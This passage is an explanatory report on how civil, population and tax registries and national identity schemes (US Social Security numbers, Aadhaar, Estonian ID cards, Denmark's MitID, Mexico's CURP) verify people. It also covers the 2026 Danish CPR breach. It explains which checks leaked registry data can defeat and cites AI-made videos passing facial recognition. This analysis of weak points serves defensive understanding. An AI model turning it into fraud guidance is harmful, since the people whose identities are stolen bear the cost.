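# Civil registries and tax identity systems as targets for AI-scaled fraud

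## Registries, identity numbers and what a check can prove

A civil registry is a state's official record of births, marriages, deaths and similar events. Many states also keep a population registry, which lists residents, and a tax registry, which lists taxpayers. Because banks, employers, clinics and government offices use these records to decide whether people are who they claim to be, fraudsters want copies of them. AI software can now do some of the work that used to limit how many victims one offender could handle, and fraud that uses it this way is called AI-scaled fraud.

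### Civil, population and tax registries

The United Nations' *Guidelines on the Legislative Framework for Civil Registration* (2023) describe how an event gets into a civil registry. Someone with a legal duty to report a birth, often the hospital, notifies the registrar, who verifies the details, enters them in the register and issues a certificate. The certificate is an official copy of all or part of the entry and has the same legal force as the entry. The legal part of a birth entry contains only the child's names, sex, date and place of birth, and the names of the parents.

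The United Nations calls the birth certificate a foundation document because authorities issue later identity documents on the basis of it. A person who gets hold of the wrong birth certificate may therefore be able to use it to get a genuine identity card. Registering a death closes the identity, and the guidelines call this step crucial to preventing identity theft.

A population registry lists people, while a civil registry lists events. Other offices continuously send it updates, so it shows who currently lives in the country and at what address. Denmark's is the Central Person Register, or CPR. According to CPR-administrationen's *CPR-systemet Udviklingsplan 2023* (2023), the development plan of the office that runs it, the register has registered about 11 million people since 1968. About 5.9 million of them live in Denmark, and most of the rest have died or moved away. The register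 holds each person's name, address, citizenship, parents and marital status. Hospitals assign numbers to newborns and report deaths, parishes report baptisms and weddings, and the immigration ministry reports new citizenships. Municipalities draw up their voter lists from the same data.

The tax authority keeps the tax registry, which contains taxpayers' numbers, their status and their filings. The United Nations classes tax administration among the "functional" identification systems, which a state builds for one particular service, unlike a national system that any office can use. The tax registry and the population registry cover slightly different people, since a foreigner can owe tax in a country without living there. Denmark gives such people an "administrative" personal number, and in 2023 about 524,000 people without a Danish residence had one. A hospital or a registrar attests to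 a birth entry, while much of the information in a tax registry is whatever the taxpayer or an employer has declared.

Countries divide the work in different ways. Peru has put civil registration and identity documents under one autonomous agency. Malawi's law treats the two as a single system, but they run on two linked electronic platforms. In some countries a local elected official holds the post of registrar, but a civil servant does the registering.

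### Identity numbers and authenticators

An identity number links a person to their record. The United Nations guidelines set out the usual rules, under which each person has one number, shares it with no one, and keeps it for life except in special circumstances such as identity theft. In Malawi, the civil registration system sends the details of a new birth to the identity system, which generates a number and returns it, and the registrar prints it on the birth certificate. The number lets a clinic, a school and a tax office be sure that they are dealing with the same child, even if another child has the same name and date of birth.

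An authenticator, unlike an identity number, is something that only the right person should have, know or be, such as a key, a secret code or a fingerprint. Estonia keeps the two well separated. Everyone there receives an identity number at birth and later chooses two PINs, which the state attaches to the person's identity credential. A stranger who learns an Estonian's number knows which record belongs to that person, but would also need the credential and the PINs to act as them.

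Elsewhere, people have often used their identity number as if it were a PIN. Danes commonly give their CPR number to identify themselves when they phone the doctor or collect prescription medicine, as the newspaper B.T. reported in *Styrelse* (2026). The habit is understandable because the number is long and odd-looking, and hardly anyone knows another person's by heart.

Many organisations hold a Dane's CPR number. Margrethe Vestager (2013), then Denmark's minister for economic affairs and the interior, listed banks, insurers, telephone companies and gyms in her speaking notes for a parliamentary hearing, and added that the number appears on passports, driving licences, health cards and payslips. B.T.'s *1039 virksomheder har fået indskærpet sikkerhed efter CPR-læk* (2026) reports that 1,039 companies, including law firms and trade unions, had access to the register itself by October 2026.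 CPR-administrationen counts about 30,000 employees and systems, in public offices and private firms, that make several hundred million lookups, searches and updates a year. It also sends out some 120,000 data files annually so that its customers can keep their own copies current. This sharing is deliberate, since the office's stated mission is to supply personal data to the public and private sectors. Every employer and clinic needs the number to find the right record, so it cannot also be a secret known only to its owner.

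The number makes a bad password for two other reasons. People can change a password after a theft, whereas an identity number is supposed to last a lifetime. Many numbers also contain personal information. Danish ones have ten digits and begin with the date of birth, as Martin (2026) notes in *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people*. South Korean ones begin with the date of birth followed by a digit for sex. The Korean government has estimated that thieves took the identity numbers and personal details of about 80 per cent of the population from banks and other targets, and it now offers PINs for use alongside the number.

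United Nations guidelines recommend random sequences for identity numbers. Norway, which expects to run out of numbers by about 2040, considered 40 alternatives to its present format. One argument for dropping personal information was that it would make clearer that the number's purpose is "to identify and not authenticate". Opponents pointed out that a number containing a date of birth is easier to remember and cheaper to keep. Norway decided to keep the date of birth but remove the digit for sex from 2032. A random number would have been better for privacy but no more secret, because the same employers and clinics would hold it.

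Vestager concluded in 2013 that the personal number is neither a PIN nor a password, and that it may supplement an identity check but must never be used alone. She also opposed publishing everyone's number, and CPR-administrationen still classes it as confidential. The number links a person's records across many databases, which is reason enough to protect it, but that doesn't make reciting it proof of identity.

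In October 2026, after a large leak from the register, Laila Reenberg, the head of Denmark's civil security agency, told reporters that organisations could no longer assume they had identified a particular citizen because someone had given them a CPR number. On Vestager's account, they could not safely assume this before the leak either.

### Three checks

A relying party is a bank, employer or office that decides whether to accept a claim of identity. It can ask three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the other two.

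In a record check, the relying party compares details such as name, number and date of birth with a registry to see whether they are true. This exposes invented people, wrong numbers and, if the registry is up to date, people who have died.

A document check tests whether the stated issuer produced the document and whether anyone has altered it since. Trained staff can examine the document by sight and touch, and software can examine an image of it or verify the issuer's digital signature if there is one. The United Nations recommends printing paper birth certificates on safety paper that reveals erasures. Chile's civil registry puts a digital code on downloadable certificates so that hospitals, insurers and schools can validate them.

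A holder check tests whether the person presenting the document is the person it describes, usually by comparing their face with a photograph. It can also involve asking the person to return a code or log in to an account that only they should control.

The US standards institute, NIST, includes all of this in identity proofing, the work of establishing who someone is before issuing them an account or a document. Its *Identity Proofing Overview*, part of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), requires organisations to confirm that the evidence is authentic, compare the applicant's core details with an authoritative or credible source, and establish that the applicant is the rightful owner of the evidence. NIST calls the document check and the record check "validation", and the holder check "verification". Using one term for the first two is a bit unfortunate, since an organisation that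 has done only the record check can easily feel that the document has passed too.

NIST also forbids using knowledge-based verification, which asks applicants for facts about themselves, to check that an applicant is the identity's holder. Anyone who has read the file can answer such questions. Denmark's civil security agency is less strict. B.T.'s *Styrelse opfordrer til øget kontrol efter CPR-sag* (2026) reports that the agency allows control questions as long as they do not rest on leaked data alone, and suggests asking for a customer or contract number. That advice mostly helps companies check existing customers, since a bank has no previous dealings with a new applicant to ask about.

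### Ana opens a bank account

Ana, an invented customer, goes to a bank branch to open an account. Her country has a population registry, a tax registry and a state identity card with a photograph.

A woman at a bank counter says she is Ana and gives the clerk a name, date of birth, address and identity number. The bank's computer compares these with the population registry, and they match. This record check gives the bank good grounds to believe that a person with this name and number exists, is alive and lives at this address. The bank is assuming that the woman at the counter is that person. The match doesn't show this, since a colleague who had seen one of Ana's payslips could have produced it too.

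She then hands over a tax certificate, a sheet from the tax authority with her name, address and taxpayer number on it. If the clerk compares the name and number with the tax registry, the bank has done another record check. This is somewhat useful because two registries now have matching details for Ana, but it doesn't test whether the tax authority issued the sheet. Somebody else could have typed it using Ana's true details, and the comparison would come out the same. For a document check, the clerk would have to ask the authority about the certificate itself or examine some feature that only the authority can produce. Even if the certificate is proven genuine, the bank still has to assume that the person presenting it is Ana, because the certificate has no photo.

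The clerk checks the photo card last, examining the printing and security features and finding no sign of tampering. The reliability of this document check depends on the clerk's training. The clerk then compares the photograph with Ana. This is the only time during the visit that the bank tests whether she is the person she claims to be.

The holder check depends heavily on the document check. A match between the face and the card shows that the woman at the counter is the woman on the card, but it shows that she is Ana only if the state issued that card with that photograph. A forged card would carry the impostor's own photograph, and her face would match it, so a bank that skips the document check gets very little from the holder check.

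Ana's bank also trusts that the office that issued the card gave it to the right person. The bank can't test this, so its check depends on how well the office did its own identity proofing. That proofing probably started from a birth certificate, which has no photograph either. Under the United Nations guidelines, identity agencies should establish that an identity exists and that only one person claims it, if necessary by looking at school records or other papers. Malawi issues an adult card only after the young person, at 16, has confirmed the details from the birth record and given biometric data.

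If Ana had applied from home, the questions would have been the same, but there would have been less evidence to answer them. NIST lists inspection by sight and touch for on-site identity proofing, but by sight alone for remote proofing.

Once the bank is satisfied, it opens the account and gives Ana a payment card with a PIN and an app that works only on her phone, which are called authenticators. From then on, the bank will rarely check who she is, only whether the customer has the card, the code or the phone. A mistake in the first identity check therefore tends to last. If the woman at the counter had been an impostor, she would now hold the authenticators for an account in Ana's name, and the real Ana would be unable to log in.

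### What a leaked registry gives away

On 5 October 2026 the Danish civil register, Det Centrale Personregister, announced in *Omfattende uautoriseret adgang til borgeres CPR-oplysninger* (2026) that someone had misused a company's lawful access to obtain the names, addresses and CPR numbers of about 8.8 million people. Whoever has that list can supply the right answers to a record check on nearly anyone in it. The list does not contain anyone's face, phone or PIN, and it does not let its holder issue documents as the state. A bank that properly checks the record, the document and the person presenting it therefore loses only one of its three checks to such a leak, while a clinic that asks callers for a name, an address and a number has no reliable check left. Many organisations are closer to the clinic's position than they realise, because comparing a certificate with a registry feels like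 checking the certificate itself. The day after the announcement, the Danish security agency advised against giving out sensitive information on the strength of a CPR number, name and address alone.

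## How national identity systems authenticate people

How useful a leaked registry is to an impostor depends on what banks and government offices require besides personal details, and these requirements vary widely by country. Americans mostly give their Social Security number and some personal details. Indians can scan a fingerprint for a central database to match. Estonians and Danes use a secret key stored on a card or phone, and Mexicans use a mix of these methods, depending on the office.

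### The US Social Security number

The US Social Security Administration began issuing Social Security numbers in 1936 to track workers' earnings, and it has issued more than 450 million. The paper card has no photograph, chip or PIN. Nearly every adult has a number and keeps it for life, so lenders and tax officials found it convenient for looking people up. Over time, many organisations also came to treat knowing the number as a sign that they were talking to the right person.

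Suppose a woman applies for a loan online, giving her name, date of birth, address and Social Security number. The lender sends these to a credit bureau, which compares them with the file it keeps on her borrowing. If she consents, the lender can also send her name, number and date of birth to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its own records and replies yes or no, adding a flag if the number's holder has died. The bureau and the agency both learn that the lender asked. These are record checks, which don't involve examining a document or testing whether the person typing is the person on file.

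An impostor with a copy of the registry therefore has everything this design requires. In 2017 thieves took data on about 147 million people, including Social Security numbers for most of them, from Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus. Lenders had been checking applicants against those files. Most of the victims still have the same numbers, since the Social Security Administration replaces one only in rare cases of continuing harm. Since 2011 the agency has assigned new numbers at random, which makes them harder to guess but doesn't protect people whose numbers thieves already have.

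US law still relies on the Social Security number (SSN). Banks must obtain an identification number for each new customer, and for Americans that is normally the SSN. In June 2025 federal regulators began letting banks collect it from a third party instead of from the customer. One argument for the change is that a bank has less excuse for treating the number as a secret if it can look it up.

### What NIST requires beyond the record check

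The final *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which NIST published in July 2025 as SP 800-63-4, keep the record check but do not accept it as sufficient on its own. Organisations must collect a government identifier, such as a Social Security, passport or driving licence number, and may check it against either an authoritative or a credible source. The Social Security Administration is an authoritative source for its own numbers. A credible source is a regulated organisation, such as a credit bureau, whose data trace back to an authority or come from several sources that it has cross-checked.

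Identity proofing begins with what NIST calls resolution, in which the organisation collects just enough information to single out one person in the population it serves. Identity numbers work well for this. The organisation then checks the document, the record and the holder. Once an applicant has passed, it sends a notice to an address it has validated, so the real person may hear about an enrolment they did not make.

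The "identity assurance level" a service needs determines how strict its checks must be. Even at the lowest level, the organisation must take steps to confirm that the details belong to the applicant. NIST's stated aims for this level include stopping automated enrolments, invented identities and the use of stolen personal information, so it treats leaks of personal data as a normal condition that even the least demanding service must withstand. The middle level requires more evidence and tougher tests, to catch stolen documents and basic forgeries. At the highest level, the applicant must meet a trained agent on site and give at least one biometric, such as a face image or fingerprint.

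To check that an applicant is the person they claim to be, NIST accepts the usual codes, logins and face comparisons, as well as the applicant reporting the amount of a tiny test payment sent to their account. A list of names, addresses and numbers does not help with any of these checks.

Organisations may never use knowledge-based verification, which relies on questions about personal facts, to confirm that an applicant is who they claim to be. They may still ask such questions to manage fraud, since a wrong answer is a reason to examine an applicant more closely. The danger is that busy staff will treat correct answers as proof of identity anyway.

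Some of NIST's fraud rules address stolen lists of personal details. Organisations must check that the applicant is not dead, and they must keep rejected applicants from working out which details were right, since a thief could use the replies to correct the list. NIST also recommends checking how recently a phone number moved to a new device and how many applications arrive in a short time. Because staff can collude with fraudsters, it requires controls on insiders.

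NIST also grades identity evidence. A bank or mobile phone account can count as "fair". "Strong" evidence must include a face image or another biometric. "Superior" evidence must also include the issuer's digital signature and come from an issuer that enrolled the person in an attended session. A Social Security card has no biometric or digital signature, so it can reach neither of the top two grades. Federal agencies must follow the guidelines, but they are voluntary for private companies, so a lender that relies only on a credit bureau match usually isn't breaking a binding NIST rule.

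### Aadhaar and central matching

Aadhaar is the twelve-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) gives residents after photographing them and scanning their ten fingerprints and both irises. Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026), a minister's answer to parliament, reports about 1.34 billion live holders and more than 170 billion authentications to date.

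Suppose a man goes to a shop to collect subsidised grain. He gives the shopkeeper his number and puts a finger on a reader, which encrypts the scan and sends it to UIDAI with the number. UIDAI uses the number to find his record and compares the scan with the one he gave when he enrolled. The shop gets back a yes or no, and the stored fingerprint never leaves UIDAI. He could instead look into a phone camera, or give the shop a one-time code that UIDAI sends to the mobile number on his record, though a code shows only that he has the phone.

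Banks often need a customer's details as well as confirmation of identity. In a variant called e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), the customer authenticates in the same way, and UIDAI then sends the bank the name, address, date of birth and photograph on the record. The bank does not need to examine a paper document because the data come straight from the issuer. This checks both the record and the person's claim to it in one step.

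The shop learns that the customer holds the number, while UIDAI learns which organisation asked about him and when. The minister told parliament that UIDAI does not collect or keep any information on the purpose of an authentication. This limits what UIDAI records, but the organisation's name will often reveal the purpose. According to Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* (2026), UIDAI released software in September 2026 that lets banks verify faces on their own servers, so the comparison no longer has to happen centrally.

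An impostor with a copy of the names, addresses and numbers could not get past a fingerprint reader. The copied details would still work where staff accept a printed Aadhaar letter or a photocopy without sending a query, as hotels and small offices commonly do. A copy of the stored fingerprints would be far more serious. UIDAI is trying to replace unchecked paper copies with offline verification, in which an organisation checks a signed code without contacting the centre. Bilkul Online's *UIDAI onboards 300 OVSEs strengthening Aadhaar offline verification* (2026) reports that 300 organisations have joined.

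Aadhaar holders carried out 2.31 billion authentications in November 2025, or about 77 million a day, according to Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025). That was about 8.5 per cent more than a year earlier. By September 2026, UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, was speaking of 100 million a day and of preparing for 250 to 300 million, as IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026) reports. Face checks are growing fastest, from 120.4 million in November 2024 to 282.9 million in November 2025. Nearly 60 per cent of the digital "life certificates" that pensioners made that month to keep their pensions used face checks (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

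The Aadhaar Act of 2016 is the legal basis for India's Aadhaar system. In 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare and tax but struck down the provision that private companies had relied on to use it. A 2019 amendment let banks and telephone companies use it again with the customer's consent. More than 3,100 benefit schemes and 360 public services now authenticate or verify people through Aadhaar.

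The minister's answer also attributes failed checks to poor connections, fingerprints or personal details that do not match, invalid codes and faulty devices, but it gives no failure rate. Indian police have investigated thefts from bank accounts in which the thieves used copies of victims' fingerprints. In 2023, UIDAI added a test of whether a live finger is on the reader.

### Private keys in Estonia and Denmark

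An Estonian identity card has a chip containing two private keys, which are long secret numbers. The chip is designed to use the keys without letting anyone read them out. Each private key has a matching public key, which the card's certificate links to the holder's name and identity number. One pair is for logging in and the other for legally binding signatures, and each has its own PIN.

To log in to a tax office website, an Estonian puts their ID card in a reader and types the first PIN. The website sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and the card's chip signs it with the private key. The website then uses the public key to verify the signature and checks with the certificate's issuer that the card is still valid. Someone who records the signature can't use it to log in later, because the next login will use a different challenge.

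When someone logs in to a website with an Estonian ID card, the website receives their identity, while the certificate's issuer learns at most that somebody asked whether the card was valid. An impostor who had the names and identity numbers from the population registry, and every Estonian's public key, still could not answer a login challenge. The private keys exist only on the cards, so there is no central store of them to leak.

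Denmark's MitID routes each login through a central service. When a Dane logs in to a bank, they type a MitID user name, and the service sends a request to the app on their phone. They open the app with a PIN, a fingerprint or their face and approve the login. The app uses a key on the phone to prove that this is the right device, and the central service confirms to the bank who has logged in. The fingerprint or face only unlocks the phone, and no central database receives it. People without a smartphone can use a small device together with a password.

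The central service takes part in every login, so its operator can see which service a person uses and when, information that the issuer of an Estonian certificate mostly lacks. The central service can also block logins from a stolen phone immediately. Most people would probably accept the loss of privacy in return for this protection, but the arrangement requires Danes to trust the operator as well as the bank.

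Nearly all Danes over 15 have a MitID, the national digital identity. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Berigtigelse af svar på DIU alm. del spm. 130 (2023-24)* (2024), a correction that the Danish digital ministry sent to parliament, puts the share at over 96 per cent on 1 July 2024. The ministry had previously reported over 98 per cent for October 2023, but lowered that figure to over 95 per cent after finding an error in the supplier's data. If about five million Danes are over 15, fewer than 200,000 of them have no MitID. Estonia goes further and requires citizens to hold an identity card from the age of 15.

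Both countries have also registered their systems under the EU's eIDAS regulation, so public offices in other member states have to accept them for many online services. The identity wallets that EU states must offer build on the same idea of a key on the holder's phone.

Both systems have weaknesses. A fault in the chips forced Estonia to replace the certificates on hundreds of thousands of cards in 2017. A fraudster can also persuade a victim to approve a login, in which case the key works correctly but gives the fraudster access. A more ordinary problem in Denmark is that MitID protects people only where an organisation requires it. Almost every adult Dane can prove their identity online with a key, but that doesn't help when a doctor's surgery accepts a CPR number over the telephone as proof of identity.

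### Mexico's mixture of numbers, keys and biometrics

Every Mexican has a CURP, an eighteen-character population number. It contains letters from the person's names, their date of birth, sex and state of birth, and two final characters that distinguish people with similar details and catch typing errors. RENAPO, the national population registry, assigns it from a birth certificate or similar document. Taxpayers also have an RFC, the tax number. An individual's thirteen-character RFC begins with the same kind of letters and the date of birth, and the tax authority, SAT, adds the last three characters.

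Mexico's CURP and RFC are both identity numbers. An employer asks a new worker for the two codes and can compare them with the records of RENAPO and SAT, which learn of the query. This is a record check like the American one, but weaker in one respect, because the codes consist mostly of facts that relatives and colleagues already know. An impostor with a copy of either registry would pass, and thieves have stolen this kind of data from the Mexican government.

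Mexico's e.firma is a private key paired with a certificate that the tax authority, SAT, issues after an appointment where officials inspect the taxpayer's papers and record their face, fingerprints and irises. The taxpayer uses it to sign returns and other documents, and Mexican tax law gives these signatures the same effect as handwritten ones. SAT, or any office that receives the document, checks the signature against the certificate. A copy of the tax registry contains certificates but no private keys, so an impostor cannot use it to sign.

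Mexican taxpayers keep their e.firma key as a password-protected file, which can be copied. A taxpayer may not notice that an accountant has kept a copy, whereas an Estonian would notice a lost ID card. SAT also accepts an RFC and an ordinary password for many online tasks, so many taxpayers rarely use the key.

Since July 2025 the Mexican government has been adding a central biometric database. A reform mainly about searching for missing people also changed the population law, and the transitional articles in Cámara de Diputados' *Ley General de Población* set short deadlines. The interior ministry had 90 days to build a Single Identity Platform, and public and private bodies had the same 90 days to start requiring the CURP for their services. The ministry had 120 days to set up a programme for collecting children's biometrics. Ibero's *Lineamientos Plataforma Única de Identidad* (2025),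 a notice from a Mexican university's legal service, gives 27 November 2025 as the publication date of the guidelines for running the platform, which was after the 90-day deadline.

Mexicans still disagree about whether they must hand over their biometrics. The law firm CCN (2025) notes that the new Article 91 Bis expressly makes the biometric CURP the mandatory national identity document, although the president and the interior minister have promised a gradual introduction. President Claudia Sheinbaum has since said that giving fingerprints or an iris scan is strictly voluntary under the law, El Cronista reports. *CURP Biométrica* (Aldama, 2026) still treated the question as open in mid-October 2026. Part of the confusion may be that organisations' legal duty to ask for the CURP is separate from any duty on individuals to give biometrics. A person can refuse to give a fingerprint and still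 find that the bank will not serve them without one.

The courts have not settled whether the scheme is constitutional. One federal tribunal in Mexico City upheld an order that spares a single claimant from giving biometrics to the platform until a judge decides the case, according to El Cronista. Another tribunal there revoked a similar order in a dispute about registering mobile phone lines, holding that the social interest outweighed the individual's protection, El Cronista also reports.

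Mexico's biometric CURP scheme is small so far. In June 2026 it was not yet available in every state (Rafael, 2026, *¿En que estados NO se puede sacar CURP biométrica en México?*). The Chihuahua state government announced a pilot from 27 July with six desks in four municipalities (Gobierno del Estado de Chihuahua, 2026, *Arranca en Chihuahua programa piloto de CURP Biométrica*). Staff take a face photograph, fingerprints and an iris scan. Participation is voluntary, and registrants receive a confirmation email but no card.

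To enroll in that pilot, an adult has to bring a certified CURP (one that RENAPO has matched with the civil registry) and an official photo ID, which can be a passport, a voter card or any photo ID from a state or municipal authority. The biometric record will be only as reliable as the weakest accepted document and the clerk who inspects it. If the clerk makes a mistake, the record will link one person's face and fingerprints to another person's name, and later checks will keep confirming the wrong identity.

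The government plans to use the fingerprints and photograph to authenticate people remotely, including customers who open bank accounts online, according to El Imparcial's *Diferencias entre la CURP Digital y Biométrica* (2026). RENAPO already has a personal identification service whose privacy notice, the *Aviso Integral del SNIP*, lists a certified CURP, an email address and the person's face as the data it collects. Remote authentication would bring Mexico close to the Indian design, but with a large difference in what the authorities learn. UIDAI undertakes not to know why an organisation is asking to authenticate someone, whereas Ibero's summary of the Mexican reform describes the CURP as a way to link a person with any record that an authority or a private body holds, so that officials can cross-check databases and receive alerts. That could well help to find missing people, but it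 also gives the state a much fuller view of ordinary life. The think tank México Evalúa argued in *Hacia un sistema digital confiable, al servicio de la ciudadanía* (2025) that the real task is building institutions able to protect the data and people's rights.

### The four designs and the three checks

| Design | Record check | Document check | Holder check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and personal details (US Social Security number) | Credit bureau or Social Security Administration compares name, number and birth date | None | None, unless the organisation adds a code, a login or a face comparison |
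| Central matching (Aadhaar) | UIDAI finds the record by number and can supply the details itself | Unnecessary for a live query; necessary if staff rely on a printed letter | UIDAI compares a finger, iris or face, or tests a one-time code |
| Private key (Estonian card, MitID) | The certificate or the central service supplies the identity data | Website verifies the certificate, or relies on the MitID service's confirmation | Card or phone, plus a PIN or the phone's own biometric unlock |
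| Mixed (Mexico) | RENAPO and SAT confirm the CURP and RFC | Strong for an e.firma certificate; by eye for most paper | Key and password with an e.firma; biometrics in some places; often none |

The entries describe how operators intend each design to work, but in practice an organisation is only as secure as the easiest route it offers. If a bank requires a private key online but resets the login over the telephone after asking for an address and an identity number, an impostor faces the same kind of check as in the American design. Recovery after a lost phone, enrolment of new users and service for people who cannot use the normal method all need the same care as the login itself, but they tend to get less.

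### Arguments about central biometrics

The best argument for a central biometric database is that it can detect when somebody enrols a second time under another name. The state compares each newcomer's fingerprints with those of everyone already enrolled. A state that wants each person to have exactly one identity has to catch these duplicates. Names and birth certificates cannot reveal them, and neither can the private key on an identity card, since one person can hold two cards.

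Suppose a biometric comparison wrongly matches two strangers once in a billion tries. When UIDAI checks a grain shop customer against a single record, that error rate hardly matters. But it has to compare each new Aadhaar applicant with about 1.34 billion records, so at the same rate it would expect 1.34 false matches for every honest applicant. This is why it collects ten fingerprints and two iris scans instead of one fingerprint.

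Fingerprints also have advantages in cost and reach, because people don't need a card, a phone or a memorised PIN. This matters in India, where many poor people share phones or cannot read. A thief who has only a list of names and numbers cannot produce a matching fingerprint. Mishra, the UIDAI chairman, told a conference that Aadhaar lets people who are far apart trust each other at low cost, according to IANS. The government also credits Aadhaar with removing duplicate and ineligible people from benefit lists, though the minister's 2026 answer gives no figure for the savings.

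Biometric systems can also falsely reject legitimate users. Every biometric comparison produces a score, and the operator chooses the score that counts as a match. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more legitimate users, and no setting eliminates both errors. UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court in 2018 that about 88 per cent of authentications for government services succeeded. That figure is old, and the failures include bad connections as well as bad scans, but the 2026 answer contains no newer figure to replace it.

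People can try again after a failed scan, so one failure does not necessarily mean a lost meal. If each attempt independently had a 12 per cent chance of failing, about 0.17 per cent of people would fail three times in a row (0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12), or some 170,000 people on a day when 100 million authenticate. But failures are not independent, because an old labourer with worn fingertips who fails once will probably fail again, both that day and on later days. The harm therefore falls repeatedly on the same people, many of whom need the benefit most.

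India's Aadhaar Act forbids officials to refuse welfare to an eligible person because an identity check failed or because the person has no Aadhaar number. Officials must accept another means of identification instead. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports that the social justice ministry restated this rule in a notification in October 2026. The rule dates from 2016, so restating it ten years later may mean that it is still not applied everywhere.

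Anyone can claim that the reader does not work for them, so the exception lets a determined impostor get through with whatever document the clerk accepts instead. Removing the exception would shut out honest people, so it is better to make it a proper check. NIST does this with "trusted referees", whom organisations train to decide cases where an applicant lacks the usual documents or fails an automated test. Referees cost money, and a rural ration shop is unlikely to have one.

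A bank can replace a stolen card, and a state can revoke a key and issue another, but a leaked fingerprint cannot be replaced. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management found that intruders had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people who had dealt with the government as employees or applicants. If several countries and banks rely on the same fingerprints, a theft from one of them weakens authentication at the others.

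Defenders of central databases can partly answer this concern by pointing out that a stolen fingerprint is useful only if a reader accepts a copy. Good live-skin tests and watchful staff make a copy harder to use, and UIDAI lets holders lock their biometrics so that a scan will not work until they unlock them. This argument is stronger for a finger scanned at a staffed counter than for a face scanned on a phone, because most people's faces are already online. *Generative AI and the Rise of Credential Fraud in Digital Public Infrastructure* (Awudu, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI-made videos passed facial recognition more than 80 per cent of the time when it lacked a robust test for a live person. The safety of India's fastest-growing authentication method, and of Mexico's plan for opening accounts remotely, therefore depends heavily on live-person tests keeping up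 with the software that makes the fakes.

A state can use biometrics without checking a central database every time someone proves their identity. It can compare fingerprints centrally once, when a person enrols, and then give them a key on a card or phone for everyday use, unlocked by a PIN or by a fingerprint checked on the device. The central database would still be a target, but it could stay offline most of the time instead of answering 100 million queries a day. This design suits Denmark or Estonia better than rural India, where the grain shop may have the only working device and customers may not own one.

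## How registries have been compromised

News reports call almost any loss of registry data a breach, whether an intruder saw a few files or copied the whole database. A bank or government office deciding what it can still trust needs to know whether the intruder gained a copy of the data, the ability to query the registry, images of people's documents, the state's document-signing keys, or the power to alter records and issue documents.

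### What an intruder can gain

A copy of the data lets its holder pass record checks, as the Danish list does. The state can't take a copy back, and it can't see when somebody searches one because the search leaves no trace at the registry. Copies go out of date, however, as people move house, marry and die.

An intruder who can query a registry gets current information, usually about one person at a time. The access ends when the operator closes the account, and staff can count the queries because they all pass through the operator's systems. The damage is normally limited to the people the intruder looked up, but with enough queries an intruder can copy the registry.

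An image of a passport or driving licence contains more than a registry entry does, including the person's face, the document number, often a signature, and the look of the document itself. In principle, it helps an impostor wherever a relying party accepts a picture in place of the document. The record check passes because the details are true, and a visual document check may also pass because the picture shows a genuine document. That leaves only the holder check to stop the impostor. The state can cancel the passport and issue another, but the owner's face and date of birth stay the same.

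A signing key is the private key with which a state signs passport chips, identity cards or digital certificates. A thief who had one could make documents that the state never issued but that would still verify as genuine. A stolen key would do the most damage when combined with a copy of the registry, because a record check would expose an invented person. To recover, the state must withdraw the key, which may also stop honest people's documents from working. Something similar happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, including the government's. An intruder produced several hundred false certificates in its name. Browser makers and the Dutch government stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

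The power to alter records or issue documents is the most serious of the five, since everyone else relies on the registry to be correct. If an intruder or a bribed clerk adds a fictitious person, that identity will pass the record check. The state may then issue a real identity card with the impostor's photograph, and the impostor will pass the document and holder checks too. An intruder could also mark a living person as dead, which can cut them off from their bank and pension.

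In autumn 2021, official apps accepted several EU Covid certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler as valid. European officials concluded that somebody had misused access to a national system for issuing certificates, not stolen a signing key as many people had suspected. The name gave these certificates away, but a false one in an ordinary name might have gone unnoticed. Nearly all the cases below involve copies, queries or images rather than falsified records. This is only mildly reassuring, because a falsified record looks like any other and is less likely to come to light.

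### Denmark, September 2026

For about ten days in September 2026, somebody used a small Danish company's lawful access to the CPR register to look up people the company had no dealings with. *‘A deeply serious incident’: Denmark’s CPR breach hits 8.8 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to officials at a press briefing on 6 October, the company's account made well over 14 million lookup attempts, of which 8.8 million returned a record.

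One firm's account made 14 million attempts in ten days, an average of about 16 a second. According to CPR-administrationen's figures, the whole register normally handles very roughly one or two million requests a day, so this account was making about as many requests as all other users combined. The company register listed two employees at the firm in July 2026.

Martin reports that Denmark's Data Protection Agency described the activity as a very large number of automated searches aimed at identifying valid CPR numbers. This explains why more than a third of the attempts found nobody, since a company checking its own customers would rarely get no match.

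Danish rules did not allow such searches. Under section 38 of the Civil Registration System Act, private companies with a legitimate interest can get data only on people they have already identified individually. In its development plan, CPR-administrationen described the same limit on private access. The register nevertheless answered 8.8 million lookups from a firm that could not have had that many customers, and nothing in the system stopped the searches while they were going on.

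Companies pay for each lookup, and on the evening of Friday 2 October the office noticed that this firm owed an enormous amount. Mikkel Leihardt, a department head at the digital ministry, confirmed to reporters that the invoicing had alerted staff to the activity. The ministry worked out the scale over the weekend. Officers from the police's National Unit for Special Crime visited the company on Saturday evening to secure evidence, the Data Protection Agency received notice on Sunday, and the government told the public on Monday.

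The misuse was discovered so soon partly by luck, because it took place in September and the office prepared its September invoices at the start of October. If the office bills monthly, as this suggests, the same searches in early October could have gone unnoticed for several weeks. The minister responsible, Christina Egelund, agreed that such a long period of misuse should have triggered warnings and admitted that the safeguards for this type of access had not been solid enough, according to B.T.'s *Misbrug af CPR-adgang stod på i ti dage* (2026).

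The 8.8 million people make up about 80 per cent of everyone on the register. Denmark has about six million residents, so at least 2.8 million of the records belong to people who have died, moved abroad or never lived there. A dead person's details are of little use if the organisation relying on them checks for deaths, but not all organisations do.

Danes can ask for name and address protection, which hides these details from most users of the register. The ministry said the breach did not reach people with this protection. Det Centrale Personregister said only that the breach did not include these people's names and addresses, and did not mention their numbers. The difference matters most to people hiding from a violent former partner, though their main concern is whether their names and addresses were exposed.

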